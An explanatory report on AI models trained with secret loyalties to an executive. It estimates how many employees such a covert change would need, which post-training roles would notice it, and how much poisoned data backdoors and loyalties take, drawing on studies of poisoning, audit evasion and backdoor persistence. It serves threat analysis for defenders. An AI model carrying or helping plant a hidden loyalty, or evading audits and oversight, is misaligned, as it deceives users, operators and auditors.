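# How many employees an executive-ordered model loyalty would require, and the odds of a leak

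## What is an executive-ordered model loyalty, and who counts as involved?

Large language models are programs that write text, answer questions and increasingly carry out work on a computer on their own. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, and a small number of companies build the most capable systems. The company that trains a model largely determines how it behaves, so a person with enough authority there could, in principle, have a model trained to favour them and tell nobody outside. Researchers call such a hidden disposition a secret loyalty, and the person or body it serves the principal. A company leader who orders a secret loyalty to themselves depends on employees, any of whom might refuse, ask questions or talk. Anyone trying to prevent or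 discover this needs to know how many employees it would take and how likely a leak would be.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that fix the strength of the connections in a neural network, rather than from a list of rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real passage and adjusts the weights. This repeats over an enormous quantity of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't respond in a consistent way. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions in the same style.

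Post-training shapes how the model responds. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning. Staff, contractors or other models write sample requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Many developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. During reinforcement learning, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or computer code, an automatic check of the result can replace the reward model.

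Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can compare versions or go back after a failure. Staff test the promising checkpoints, and the company releases one. Training usually continues after release. Developers also keep helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusals, for internal use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training techniques and to extra computing power at the time of use, where earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. It also describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, so an engineer who suspects a model has to test its behaviour, examine its internals with immature tools, or go back to the records of what went into its training, rather than read the code for a suspicious line as with ordinary software.

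### What makes a loyalty secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators (the businesses that build products on the model), auditors or users. The definition also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the social effects of advanced AI.

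The intent condition excludes some cases that look bad. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as an unintended result of what the model had learned about its maker. If that account is right, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, even though it favoured Musk and had not been announced, because nobody planned it and there were no participants to count. Outsiders could see only the behaviour, which can look much the same whether it is accidental or deliberate.

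The secrecy condition excludes far more. It rules out an announced house style, such as short answers, a cheerful tone or mentions of the company's own products, and any open policy choice, even a contentious one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and promises to be open about the ways in which Claude's behaviour differs from those intentions. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. A secret loyalty would also be a set of aims that someone had trained into a model, but the constitution is published, which Anthropic reasons lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended.

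Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, since people can see them and object. They want technical defences against secret loyalties, which escape all three. They see one advantage for the defender, because a secret loyalty has a principal and an auditor can test whether the model favours named people. When a model's goals drift from its developers' intentions by accident, an auditor has no particular beneficiary to look for.

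A borderline case is a company that tilts its model towards its own products without telling anyone outside. The tilt fits the definition, with the company as principal, but dozens of employees might know of it as ordinary commercial policy. A model's loyalty to an executive personally is harder to keep secret, because the executive has to hide it from the company as well as the public.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines in advance to continuous assessment of every context. Action-space breadth ranges from one pre-specified action to actions the model chooses itself. Suppose an executive who owns a teapot museum wants a model to promote it secretly. If the loyalty is narrow on both dimensions, the model adds the sentence "The teapot museum is worth a visit" whenever a user names one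 particular town, and does nothing else. This is a backdoor, a fixed hidden behaviour that appears only when a set trigger is present. If the loyalty is broad on both dimensions, the model may use any conversation to improve the museum's reputation, in whatever way suits the occasion, such as adding a detour to a travel plan, praising the museum in a school essay, or reviewing a rival collection slightly less favourably. The dimensions can vary separately, so a model might also add the same fixed sentence to every reply, or respond to the one town's name in whatever way suits the conversation.

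Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into openly available models, and auditors who could only question those models failed to find them. It is not yet known whether present methods can produce broad loyalties. Training a model to produce a single fixed sentence is a very different task from training it to serve someone's interests in general, so an estimate of the number of people needed for the first is little guide to the second.

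### What an executive has that another insider lacks

An engineer who wanted to tamper with a model for his own reasons would have only the access his job gives him and would have to hide the work from his manager. An executive can assign work to people he chooses, grant exceptions to rules and limit who may see a project. He can explain these decisions as ordinary business, since such decisions usually are. AI companies have sound commercial reasons to keep unreleased models confidential, so a restricted project is unlikely to alarm anybody.

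Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might seize power with AI and contains the fullest discussion of this authority. It argues that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the most capable models on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and that employees would find it hard to stop him even if they wanted to. Senior figures also influence who gets computing power. In one of the report's invented scenarios, some engineers ask for ethical limits on an AI system that will replace senior staff, and management refuses, saying the limits would harm productivity. Even if nobody has a hidden purpose at that point, the company ends up with a system that would later obey an order to insert a secret loyalty. The report recommends that developers build security that also holds against senior executives,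 a stricter standard than keeping out thieves and junior staff.

However, people with authority do not always have technical skill or access. A chief executive may never have started a training run, and one without the technical skill needs somebody who has it. Senior technical leads can have direct access to the training systems, the use of helpful-only models and enough standing to get round a security or monitoring requirement, which makes them at least as well placed as the executive to instil a loyalty. Both groups would probably be among the last whose jobs a company automated.

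An executive is in a weaker position than a rogue engineer in one respect, because the engineer can act alone while an executive's order needs someone to receive it. Unless the recipient is an AI system, the secret starts with either two people or one person and a deceived subordinate.

### Who counts as involved

The count depends heavily on what "involved" means. Security specialists already make one of the necessary distinctions, between knowing and unknowing participants. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes an American definition of insider threat that covers a person who uses authorized access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

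A witting participant knows the purpose of the covert change and helps with it, like a researcher who prepares training examples knowing that they serve the executive. An unwitting contributor helps through ordinary work without knowing the purpose, like an engineer who keeps the training run going or a contractor who writes sample answers to someone else's specification. A bystander takes no part but could notice signs of the change, like a tester who sees an odd result or a colleague who wonders why a project has used so much computing power.

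An unwitting contributor who works out the purpose and carries on becomes a witting participant. If he stops and keeps quiet, he becomes a bystander who knows. Any estimate of the risk of a leak should include him even though he did nothing, because he can reveal the secret as well as any accomplice can. The number of people able to expose the work can therefore be much larger than the minimum number of witting participants needed to do it.

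Exposure can come through a leak or through outside discovery. A leak is disclosure by someone inside, deliberate or accidental. It includes an employee going to a journalist and an unwitting contributor mentioning a strange data set to a friend at another company. Outside discovery is detection by users, researchers, auditors or journalists without an insider's help. The chance of a leak rises with the number of people involved and the number of years, a relation that several researchers have put into formulas. The chance of outside discovery depends on how many people use and test the model and how good their tests are, so an executive cannot lower it by involving fewer people.

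In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (August 2025), Davidson gave an example of how long the risk can last. A company trains a secretly loyal model, somebody keeps the weights, and five years later someone invents a new testing procedure and applies it. This is outside discovery if an outside auditor runs the test, but it is a leak if an employee runs it on a stored checkpoint and makes the result public, even though nobody in the original group disclosed anything.

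### Why the number matters

Large-scale wrongdoing has usually needed many cooperating people. Forethought notes that even dictators rely on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to run the government, and a workforce to keep the economy going. Their reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a check on power through much of history. On AXRP, Davidson said that after a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the country returned to more democratic government, since the soldiers were part of the same society as everyone else.

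Employees inside a company can check an executive by refusing to help or by revealing the plan. An employee who refuses withholds labour the executive needs and also knows what the executive wanted, so each failed attempt to recruit someone adds to the number of people who could reveal the plan. An executive who needs five willing specialists may have to approach more than five.

One weakness of the argument is that a crowd is a poor safeguard when its members do not know what the others think. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* for a tactic in which coup plotters call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait while nobody objects. A plotter in a company cannot copy this, because announcing a secret loyalty to a room would reveal it. But several bystanders might each notice something odd and assume that the others find it normal.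 A more serious weakness is that some contributors may be unwitting, and people cannot object to a purpose they do not know about. Even if a thousand employees had worked on a model, the check would depend on the few who understood what they were doing and on whoever happened to notice.

In April 2025 Forethought judged that the most likely principal was an executive at a leading AI project, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. It also thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult at the time, because the training took a lot of technical work, but it expected this to get easier as AI systems took over that work. Davidson also said on AXRP that August that it would be very difficult, and gave further reasons: models' personalities were still haphazard, records of the training data would exist,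 and a company could not predict what its own employees or outside testers might try.

These are informed opinions, and neither the report nor the interview gives the number of people needed. When asked who would be best placed, Davidson named the staff who shape a model's personality in post-training, then the alignment staff who test for hidden goals. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, said he knew less than he had thought about the internal structure of these companies, and Davidson said he didn't know it either.

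## Which employees handle a model between pre-training and release?

Commercial AI companies publish little about how they divide the work between pre-training and release. The most detailed public accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases its models with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes a complete post-training process and lists who did which part. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) covers a family of models from the raw text onwards, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) applies much of the same post-training to a model with a different internal design.

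These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and far fewer people built them, so the head counts are a weaker guide to commercial staffing. The order of the steps should still resemble commercial practice, since Lambert and colleagues drew partly on details that companies had disclosed.

Post-training in Tülu 3 has four stages. Staff collect and write the data, then carry out supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their largest reasoning model, including about nine days of post-training. They ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. The 56 days exclude the earlier research that produced the recipe.

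### Preparing the data

A pipeline starts with a decision about what the model should be like. At Ai2 this was a list of skills, including reasoning, coding, following instructions and safety. A commercial company may add a document about character and values, such as Anthropic's constitution. Whoever edits such a document can influence much of the later training, particularly where a model uses it to write training data. But many colleagues read it and could see a passage favouring the executive. The people who write the specification would probably not be involved in a covert change, but they are well placed to notice one because they know better than most people how the model is supposed to behave.

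Data vendors hire people to write sample answers and to choose between pairs of answers. A rater sees almost nothing beyond the items on his own screen, and he has little influence because raters often disagree. When Lambert and colleagues collected four human judgments on each pair of answers for one of their tests, the raters agreed with one another only 67% of the time.

Synthetic data has reduced the need for human annotators. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote math problems and their solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs. A researcher who writes the instructions for such a model does work that once took many annotators, so fewer people see the examples as they are written.

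Data engineers collect, clean and mix the sources, and they see more of other people's work than almost anyone else in the pipeline. The Tülu 3 team reviewed each public data set by hand, traced where its parts came from, and excluded a well-known collection of shared chatbot conversations because the users had never agreed to its use in training. They also removed examples containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI". A similar search would find an executive's name if it appeared openly in the data. Ettinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they capped the share of one source of real user conversations, and that anyone who had read those prompts for a month would do the same.

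In *AI Integrity*, a report on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that most post-training data is private, so tampering with it generally requires an insider. They think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than text from the internet because companies expect attackers to come from outside. A data engineer could contribute to the tampering by adding a colleague's file without knowing its purpose.

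### Running the training

Fine-tuning researchers choose the final mix of training examples and the settings, and they start the runs, so they have the most direct influence on the model's behaviour. If a covert change requires anyone besides the executive to take part knowingly, that person is most likely a fine-tuning researcher or a data engineer working closely with one.

These researchers also check one another's choices. To see what each source of data contributed, Lambert and colleagues retrained the smaller Tülu 3 model several times, leaving out one source each time. Without the synthetic examples that a model had written from the viewpoint of invented characters, the score on a test of instruction following fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The team also left out some outside data sets that had not helped in early experiments. In a team that works like this, a colleague may ask why a batch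 of examples that improves nothing is still in the training data.

Reward modellers decide what counts as a better answer, so a biased reward model could influence every answer it scores. Ai2 did preference tuning without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of answers. Other language models judged many of the pairs. In such a pipeline, the sensitive job belongs to whoever chooses the judge and writes its instructions.

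A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring the results. Its builders can change what earns a reward, but they have little room for favouritism in mathematics, where the correct answer is the same whoever benefits, and more in general conversation. Ettinger and colleagues ran a control experiment that gave the model random rewards, and its scores stayed flat or got worse. They were checking for test questions in the training data, but researchers who run such controls are also more likely to notice when a reward has an unintended effect.

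Infrastructure engineers keep the machines working, and other staff or managers decide who gets computing power. Training the largest Tülu 3 model used 256 processors, and the team had to watch it closely because of communication failures and hardware faults. These employees can see who started a run and how much computing power it uses, but they have little reason to read the training examples. They would help with a covert change simply by doing their normal work.

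### Testing, approval and use

Evaluation occupied 14 people, more than any other part of Tülu 3. Evaluators see the output of every serious candidate model, and some of their tests are deliberately hidden from developers. Lambert and colleagues set aside one group of tests and did not look at its scores during development. That group measured skills and included no safety tests, so a model that favoured a particular person could have scored well on all of it.

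Red-teamers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Because they choose their own lines of questioning, they are more likely than a fixed test to find something strange. Ai2 staff also tested models informally by talking to them and judging how they behaved, which Ettinger and colleagues call a "vibe test". In an internal demonstration, two configurations that scored almost the same as their rivals showed undesirable behaviour that the automatic tests had not detected.

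The people who approve a release choose between finished candidates, usually using scores and reports prepared by others. At Ai2, the team ranked the checkpoints by average score, then chose one using answer length and vibe tests. An approver who doesn't know about a covert change can defeat it by choosing a different checkpoint. The company's approval rules determine whether approvers must also review how a checkpoint was made.

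A system prompt is text that the company places before each conversation to instruct the model. Changing it requires no training, but it is written in ordinary language that any colleague with access can read. Serving engineers then load the approved checkpoint and run it for users, and they can also affect its behaviour without retraining it. Merrill and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply unless they switched off two speed optimisations in the serving software. Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone could replace an approved model's weights with a separately trained version. They recommend that developers sign each checkpoint cryptographically and verify its origin at every stage.

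The table gives the position each role would most often have if the covert change happened in training. A company may give several of these roles to one person or split one role between teams.

| Role | What the person can change | What the person sees of others' work | Likely position in a covert change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The written aims that later training follows | Colleagues' edits; behaviour that departs from the text | Bystander |
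| Data vendors and raters | Single examples or choices | Almost nothing | Unwitting contributor |
| Data engineering | Which examples enter the mix, and in what proportion | Most sources and their origins | Unwitting contributor; participant if he knows what an addition is for |
| Fine-tuning | The final mix, the settings and the run | The data, earlier checkpoints, colleagues' comparisons | Probably at least one participant |
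| Reward modelling | What counts as a better answer | Raters' choices and many of the model's answers | Unwitting contributor; participant if the change works through the scoring |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Tasks and the way they are scored | Reward records and sample answers | Unwitting contributor; participant if the change works through the tasks |
| Infrastructure and compute allocation | Which jobs run, and when | Who runs what, and at what size; seldom the content | Unwitting contributor |
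| Evaluation | Which tests a candidate faces | Scores and answers of all serious candidates | Bystander, well placed to notice |
| Red-teaming | Nothing in the model itself, but a finding can delay release | The model's behaviour under pressure | Bystander, well placed to notice |
| Release approval | Which checkpoint the company releases | Summaries of scores and test reports | Bystander who can block the change without knowing of it |
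| System prompts | Instructions placed before each conversation | Colleagues' edits and the finished model | Bystander, unless the loyalty is in the prompt |
| Serving | Which copy runs, and with what settings | The approved checkpoint and its performance | Unwitting contributor |

### Why a long list of authors overstates the number

Reports on large models can have very long author lists. The report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Lambert and colleagues compare with their own, has well over 100 authors. A covert change to such a model would not necessarily need the cooperation of a large share of those authors.

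The Tülu 3 report lists 22 people under six kinds of work, from supervised fine-tuning to mentoring. The lists contain 45 entries, so each person appears about twice on average. Seven people worked on supervised fine-tuning, seven on preference tuning and five on reinforcement learning, but only nine different people worked on any of the three, and four of them worked on all three.

Tülu 3 was only a post-training project. In a report on a complete model, the share of authors who worked on post-training is likely to be smaller. The *Olmo 3* report has 67 authors, 30 of them marked as core contributors, and covers everything from processing trillions of words of text to the last round of reinforcement learning. The *Olmo Hybrid* report has 22 authors. It lists one post-training lead and about five helpers, who worked on tasks such as fine-tuning, data for tool use and debugging. Other people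 handled evaluation and release.

Six out of 22 is a little over a quarter. At the same share, a company with 400 names on its report would have had about 110 people working on post-training, which is still a large group. But an author list credits all the work on a model over months or years, including that of people who designed the network or cleaned web pages long before anyone thought about the model's personality. Most of them could finish their part without the others' consent, and a covert change would rely on their ordinary work without requiring their agreement.

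Author lists also leave people out. Lambert and colleagues thank 14 non-authors for building the public demonstration of their models. Raters and data vendors rarely appear by name either. These omissions matter for the risk of a leak because each of those people might notice something. Author lists are therefore more useful for estimating the number of bystanders than the number of participants a covert change needs.

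### The "five to ten people" remark

In April 2025, OpenAI published "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", a recorded discussion in which members of the team talked about building that model. One speaker thought that a team of about five to ten could now retrain GPT-4, an earlier model that had taken hundreds of people to build.

The remark suggests that few people are needed to repeat a method once it works and the software exists. Most of the original labour went into finding out what would work. This is a reason to expect that an executive with a secret purpose will need fewer people as the field matures.

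It is a poor guide to a frontier release, though. The small team would inherit systems that many others had built, and would probably depend on people outside the team to keep the machines running. It would also be repeating something known to be possible, whereas training a new model tends to break the tools used to train the last one. According to an extract in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4. Much of the discussion summarised in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* concerns the difficulty of scaling up and the unexpected problems that came with it.

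A retrained GPT-4 would also be of little use to the executive, because a secret loyalty matters only in a model that people use, and few would choose GPT-4 over a newer model. His change would have to be in the version that the company releases after other teams have tested it and compared it with other candidates. But he would not need a team to train a whole model, because the company would be doing that anyway. He could therefore need more or fewer than five to ten participants.

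### What raises the count

Later training can weaken what earlier training put in. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 94.4 on safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 89.0 after preference tuning and 88.3 after reinforcement learning, even though the preference data included safety examples. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 93.1 to 85.5 over the same stages, while the largest version's score barely changed. The whole team wanted to keep these safety behaviours, but a covert disposition would be reinforced in later training only if someone who knew about it kept doing so.

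Ettinger and colleagues report a more complete change. They built a model that gives short answers from a checkpoint that had learned to write out long reasoning first. Further fine-tuning removed the reasoning habit entirely, but the model still did better on tests than one built without the earlier step. So a conspicuous habit can disappear while less visible effects of the same training remain. It is hard to say whether a secret loyalty would be more like the habit or the less visible effects. Anthropic researchers, whose work Banerjee and Aarne cite, have trained backdoors that persisted through later safety training, but those were simple behaviours tied to a trigger.

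Choosing between training runs makes it harder to get a covert change into the released model. Ai2 ran each stage several times and chose between the results, so a change present in only one run could disappear if another run scored better. At one point Ettinger and colleagues carried two candidates forward from preference tuning to reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and the other with better vibe tests. A person making a covert change would have to get it into whichever candidate won, which requires access to more of the work, or influence the choice, which may require another participant.

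Companies also release models in families. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 base models in two sizes and made several variants from them, including one that reasons at length and another for quick replies. A change reaches all the variants only if it is made before they branch, and it then has to last through more training. Ai2 released an updated version, Olmo 3.1, soon afterwards. An executive who wanted a lasting loyalty would face the same problem with every new version.

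Reusing data could make a covert change easier. For *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues took the data for two of their three post-training stages unchanged from Olmo 3, and for the third they only added examples of tool use. If the old data had contained a covert change, it would have entered the new model's training without anyone repeating the work.

Staff also change between projects. Nine people trained Tülu 3 in November 2024, and *Olmo Hybrid*, from April 2026, lists only two of them, Nathan Lambert and Jacob Morrison. The other seven may still have been at Ai2, since *Olmo Hybrid* was a smaller project with a different purpose. But the change suggests that an effort to keep models loyal through several releases could not count on the same few specialists. Each replacement would have to be recruited, and the person replaced would still know the secret.

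### A starting range

An executive who lacks the technical skill to make a model loyal needs at least one person who has it. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with the data and the weights, attract less attention inside the company than an executive does. Whether the executive needs more than one person depends on several assumptions, and no published study has measured the number.

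This estimate is for a narrow loyalty, because Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for somebody across many situations. It assumes that people rather than AI agents do the skilled work, and that evaluators, red-teamers, approvers and infrastructure staff do not knowingly take part. It also assumes that the company has no effective multi-party authorization for changes to training data. If it does, the people who must approve a change either knowingly join in or become an obstacle.

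On these assumptions, one or two people would prepare the change. Another one to three would see it through training and confirm that it had survived, with the higher number applying if separate teams run the stages. Keeping it in place over several releases might require up to three more, as people change jobs and methods change. The total is two to eight knowing participants besides the executive, with the low end for a single release and the high end for a loyalty renewed in later ones.

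An executive might need only one employee to make a model loyal. Four people worked on every stage of training Tülu 3, and someone with a similar role at a commercial company might manage alone. Two seems a better starting figure for a frontier company, where different teams probably run the different stages, but this is a guess because these companies don't publish their structure. The upper limit is close to nine, the size of the team that did all the training for Tülu 3. The number could be higher if the first attempts failed and the executive had to bring in others.

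There is not enough evidence to estimate a range for the number of employees a broad loyalty would require. Such a loyalty would probably need a research project before anyone could attempt it in a released model, and the project's researchers would be additional participants.

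## How much data and compute would a covert change take?

A narrow covert change would probably need no more data and compute than one post-training researcher can already use. If it needed much more, someone would have to approve the extra, and the executive would have to either recruit or deceive that person. Nobody has yet measured how much data and compute a broad loyalty would need.

Most of the evidence on how much data a covert change would take comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone adds training examples meant to cause behaviour the developer has not approved. The attacker in these studies is usually an outsider who posts text on the web and hopes a developer will collect it. An employee acting on an executive's order already has access to the data.

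### The 250-document result

Until recently, researchers usually measured the strength of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This suggested that larger models were safer, because they are trained on more text and 0.1% of it would be an impractically large amount for an outsider to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

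The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, meant to make the model write gibberish after a set phrase and behave normally otherwise. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on either half or double the usual amount of text. With three repeats of every combination, they trained 72 models.

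With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any model size. With 250, it worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels, and made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of an employee working in post-training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, but only when a set phrase was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model saw. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In earlier work from 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues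 needed only about 100 planted examples in instruction tuning to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive a commercial model's post-training, and its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It added that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model bypass its safety training than to make it write gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model.

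Anthropic thought the finding would be of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was getting any examples into a company's training data, however many they needed. This reasoning applies only to outsiders, since data engineers and fine-tuning researchers add examples to the training data as part of their jobs. Banerjee and Aarne's comparison of possible attackers lists individual access and expertise as an insider's main limits. An executive can get around those limits by combining several people's access, but each person adds to the number of employees involved.

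### Does the number stay constant?

Later studies support the result for some planted behaviours but not for others. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that uses planted examples to make a model reveal the private data in its fine-tuning set. With 100 planted examples, the attack worked about equally well as the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000.

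In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Andrew Draganov and colleagues planted a diffuse preference in a model. The share of planted examples mattered more than their number. A data set with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 was as potent as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A loyalty is more like a preference than like gibberish. If loyalties follow the same rule, the planted data would have to grow with the company's own data, and it would be hard to hide from colleagues if it made up a large part of the mix.

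Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples could strengthen a planted behaviour in small models, though the models still needed a minimum number of planted examples. A company that tests a suspicious batch of data separately from the rest of the training data could therefore underestimate the batch's effect.

The number of planted documents needed also depends on the behaviour being planted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands into a computer. They planted documents in the pre-training text so that the agent would run a particular harmful command when a trigger was present. In one series of tests on the largest model, planted documents made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents. After all the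 later training, for 20% of the test prompts, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With 2,500 planted documents, the figure was 1.4%.

So ten times as many documents as had reliably caused gibberish produced only a weak effect here. The comparison is rough, because Souly and colleagues measured their main result straight after pre-training, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after post-training as well, and the low figure comes from a single training run. Still, it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough for every kind of change to a model.

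### From a fixed response to a loyalty

In all the backdoor experiments above, the attacker chose both the trigger and the response, and the model only had to learn to connect them. Training a model to add the teapot museum's fixed sentence is the same kind of task. A model with a general loyalty to the museum's owner has to recognise a chance to help him in a conversation it has never seen, work out how, and judge whether acting would reveal the loyalty.

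Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured part of this difference in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users who already held extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. This loyalty is still narrow, but the model has to recognise a type of situation and write its own reply. Their data set had about 60,000 conversations, and the trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations designed to elicit it, with almost the same rate at all three sizes.

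For comparison, they used the same method to train the 7-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. After about 900 examples, it did so every time. The loyalty took nearly 70 times as much data and was less reliable.

The loyalty also weakened outside the conditions of its training. The three models showed it in 40% to 50% of their conversations with an automated auditor that knew what to look for. These figures are rough, because each model had only 20 conversations, and the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations even without the special training. Lamerton and Roger thought an attacker with more resources and better data could make the behaviour more reliable. An executive who wanted a dependable loyalty would probably have to pay for several rounds of this work.

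They also trained versions in which planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, but kept the number of times the model saw a planted example at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations respectively, and they attributed the differences to chance. For this loyalty, the number of exposures seems to have mattered more than the share of planted data, unlike for the preference in *Phantom Transfer*. It is unclear whether a broader loyalty would behave like this loyalty or like that preference.

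Preparing a data set of 60,000 conversations need not take many people. The paper has two authors, who thank several others for advice, and language models wrote the conversations. One fine-tuning researcher at an AI company could produce that many. But planting more examples gives colleagues and automatic checks more chances to find one. When another model rated a sample of 100 conversations from the 12.5% mix, five of the seven it marked as most concerning were planted. In the 3.125% mix, one of the three it marked was planted. Lamerton and Roger think a single flagged example should be enough to start an investigation, but they warn that more sophisticated poisoning may escape such checks.

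### Would a broad loyalty need still more?

A covert loyalty might take more data than a narrower change because the training examples would have to cover far more situations. A model trained on a few kinds of conversation may learn to be loyal only in those. To pursue the executive's interests when writing computer code, advising a minister or training another model, it might need examples of many such tasks. It might also need examples of when to hold back, since a model that promoted the executive at every opportunity would soon attract attention.

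The main counterargument is that a capable model has already learned most of what it needs in pre-training. The pre-training data covers who a well-known executive is, which companies he owns and roughly what he would want. It also includes a great deal of writing by and about people who quietly favour one side, such as advertisers and propagandists. If so, further training only has to bring out an existing pattern, which might take few examples. This would help less with an executive whom the public has hardly heard of.

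Experiments on small models offer some support. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on a narrow set of harmless examples made a model answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century, and they got a similar effect in two small open models. Loyalty requires much more than a change of persona, however. A model can imitate a Victorian in a short answer without pursuing any aim across tasks, and knowing what an executive wants is different from consistently working toward it. The disagreement is mostly about how large that difference is, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still treats it as an open question whether present methods can produce broad loyalties.

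A model that learns a lot from a few examples may also learn the wrong thing. In one variant of Lamerton and Roger's model, the loyalty spread to other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended beneficiary. It appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about the wrong politician, although the true figure may be nearer 13 because the model that judged the answers tended to over-report. An executive who tried to make a model loyal to himself could get one that favours chief executives in general. Clarke and colleagues also found that, under certain conditions, training a model on examples of cheating in small tasks could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Side effects like these would give evaluators and red-teamers more to notice, and correcting them would take more data and experiments.

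### Does the change survive later training?

A covert change needs one person with access at one moment, unless it fades and someone has to renew it. The ordinary post-training of Tülu 3 weakened some safety behaviours that its developers wanted to keep. Souly and colleagues also found that a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how the planted examples had been mixed into the data, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about what made the backdoor last longer.

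Hu and colleagues' backdoors were more durable. For one type of trigger, their largest agent ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. All three stages used clean data. After the last stage, the figure was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. A second type of trigger worked much less often but showed the same pattern across model sizes. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain rare associations through later training. If this continues at commercial scale, a developer could not rely on its normal post-training to remove a backdoor.

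These results concern a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that a model cannot memorise would last as well. A developer who suspects hidden behaviour can also train the model further to remove it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) leaves open whether a developer who trains last could remove a hidden loyalty without knowing what triggers it.

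The number of people needed is probably towards the lower end of the two-to-eight range if the backdoor is durable, and towards the higher end if the loyalty fades with each round of training.

### The cost in computing power

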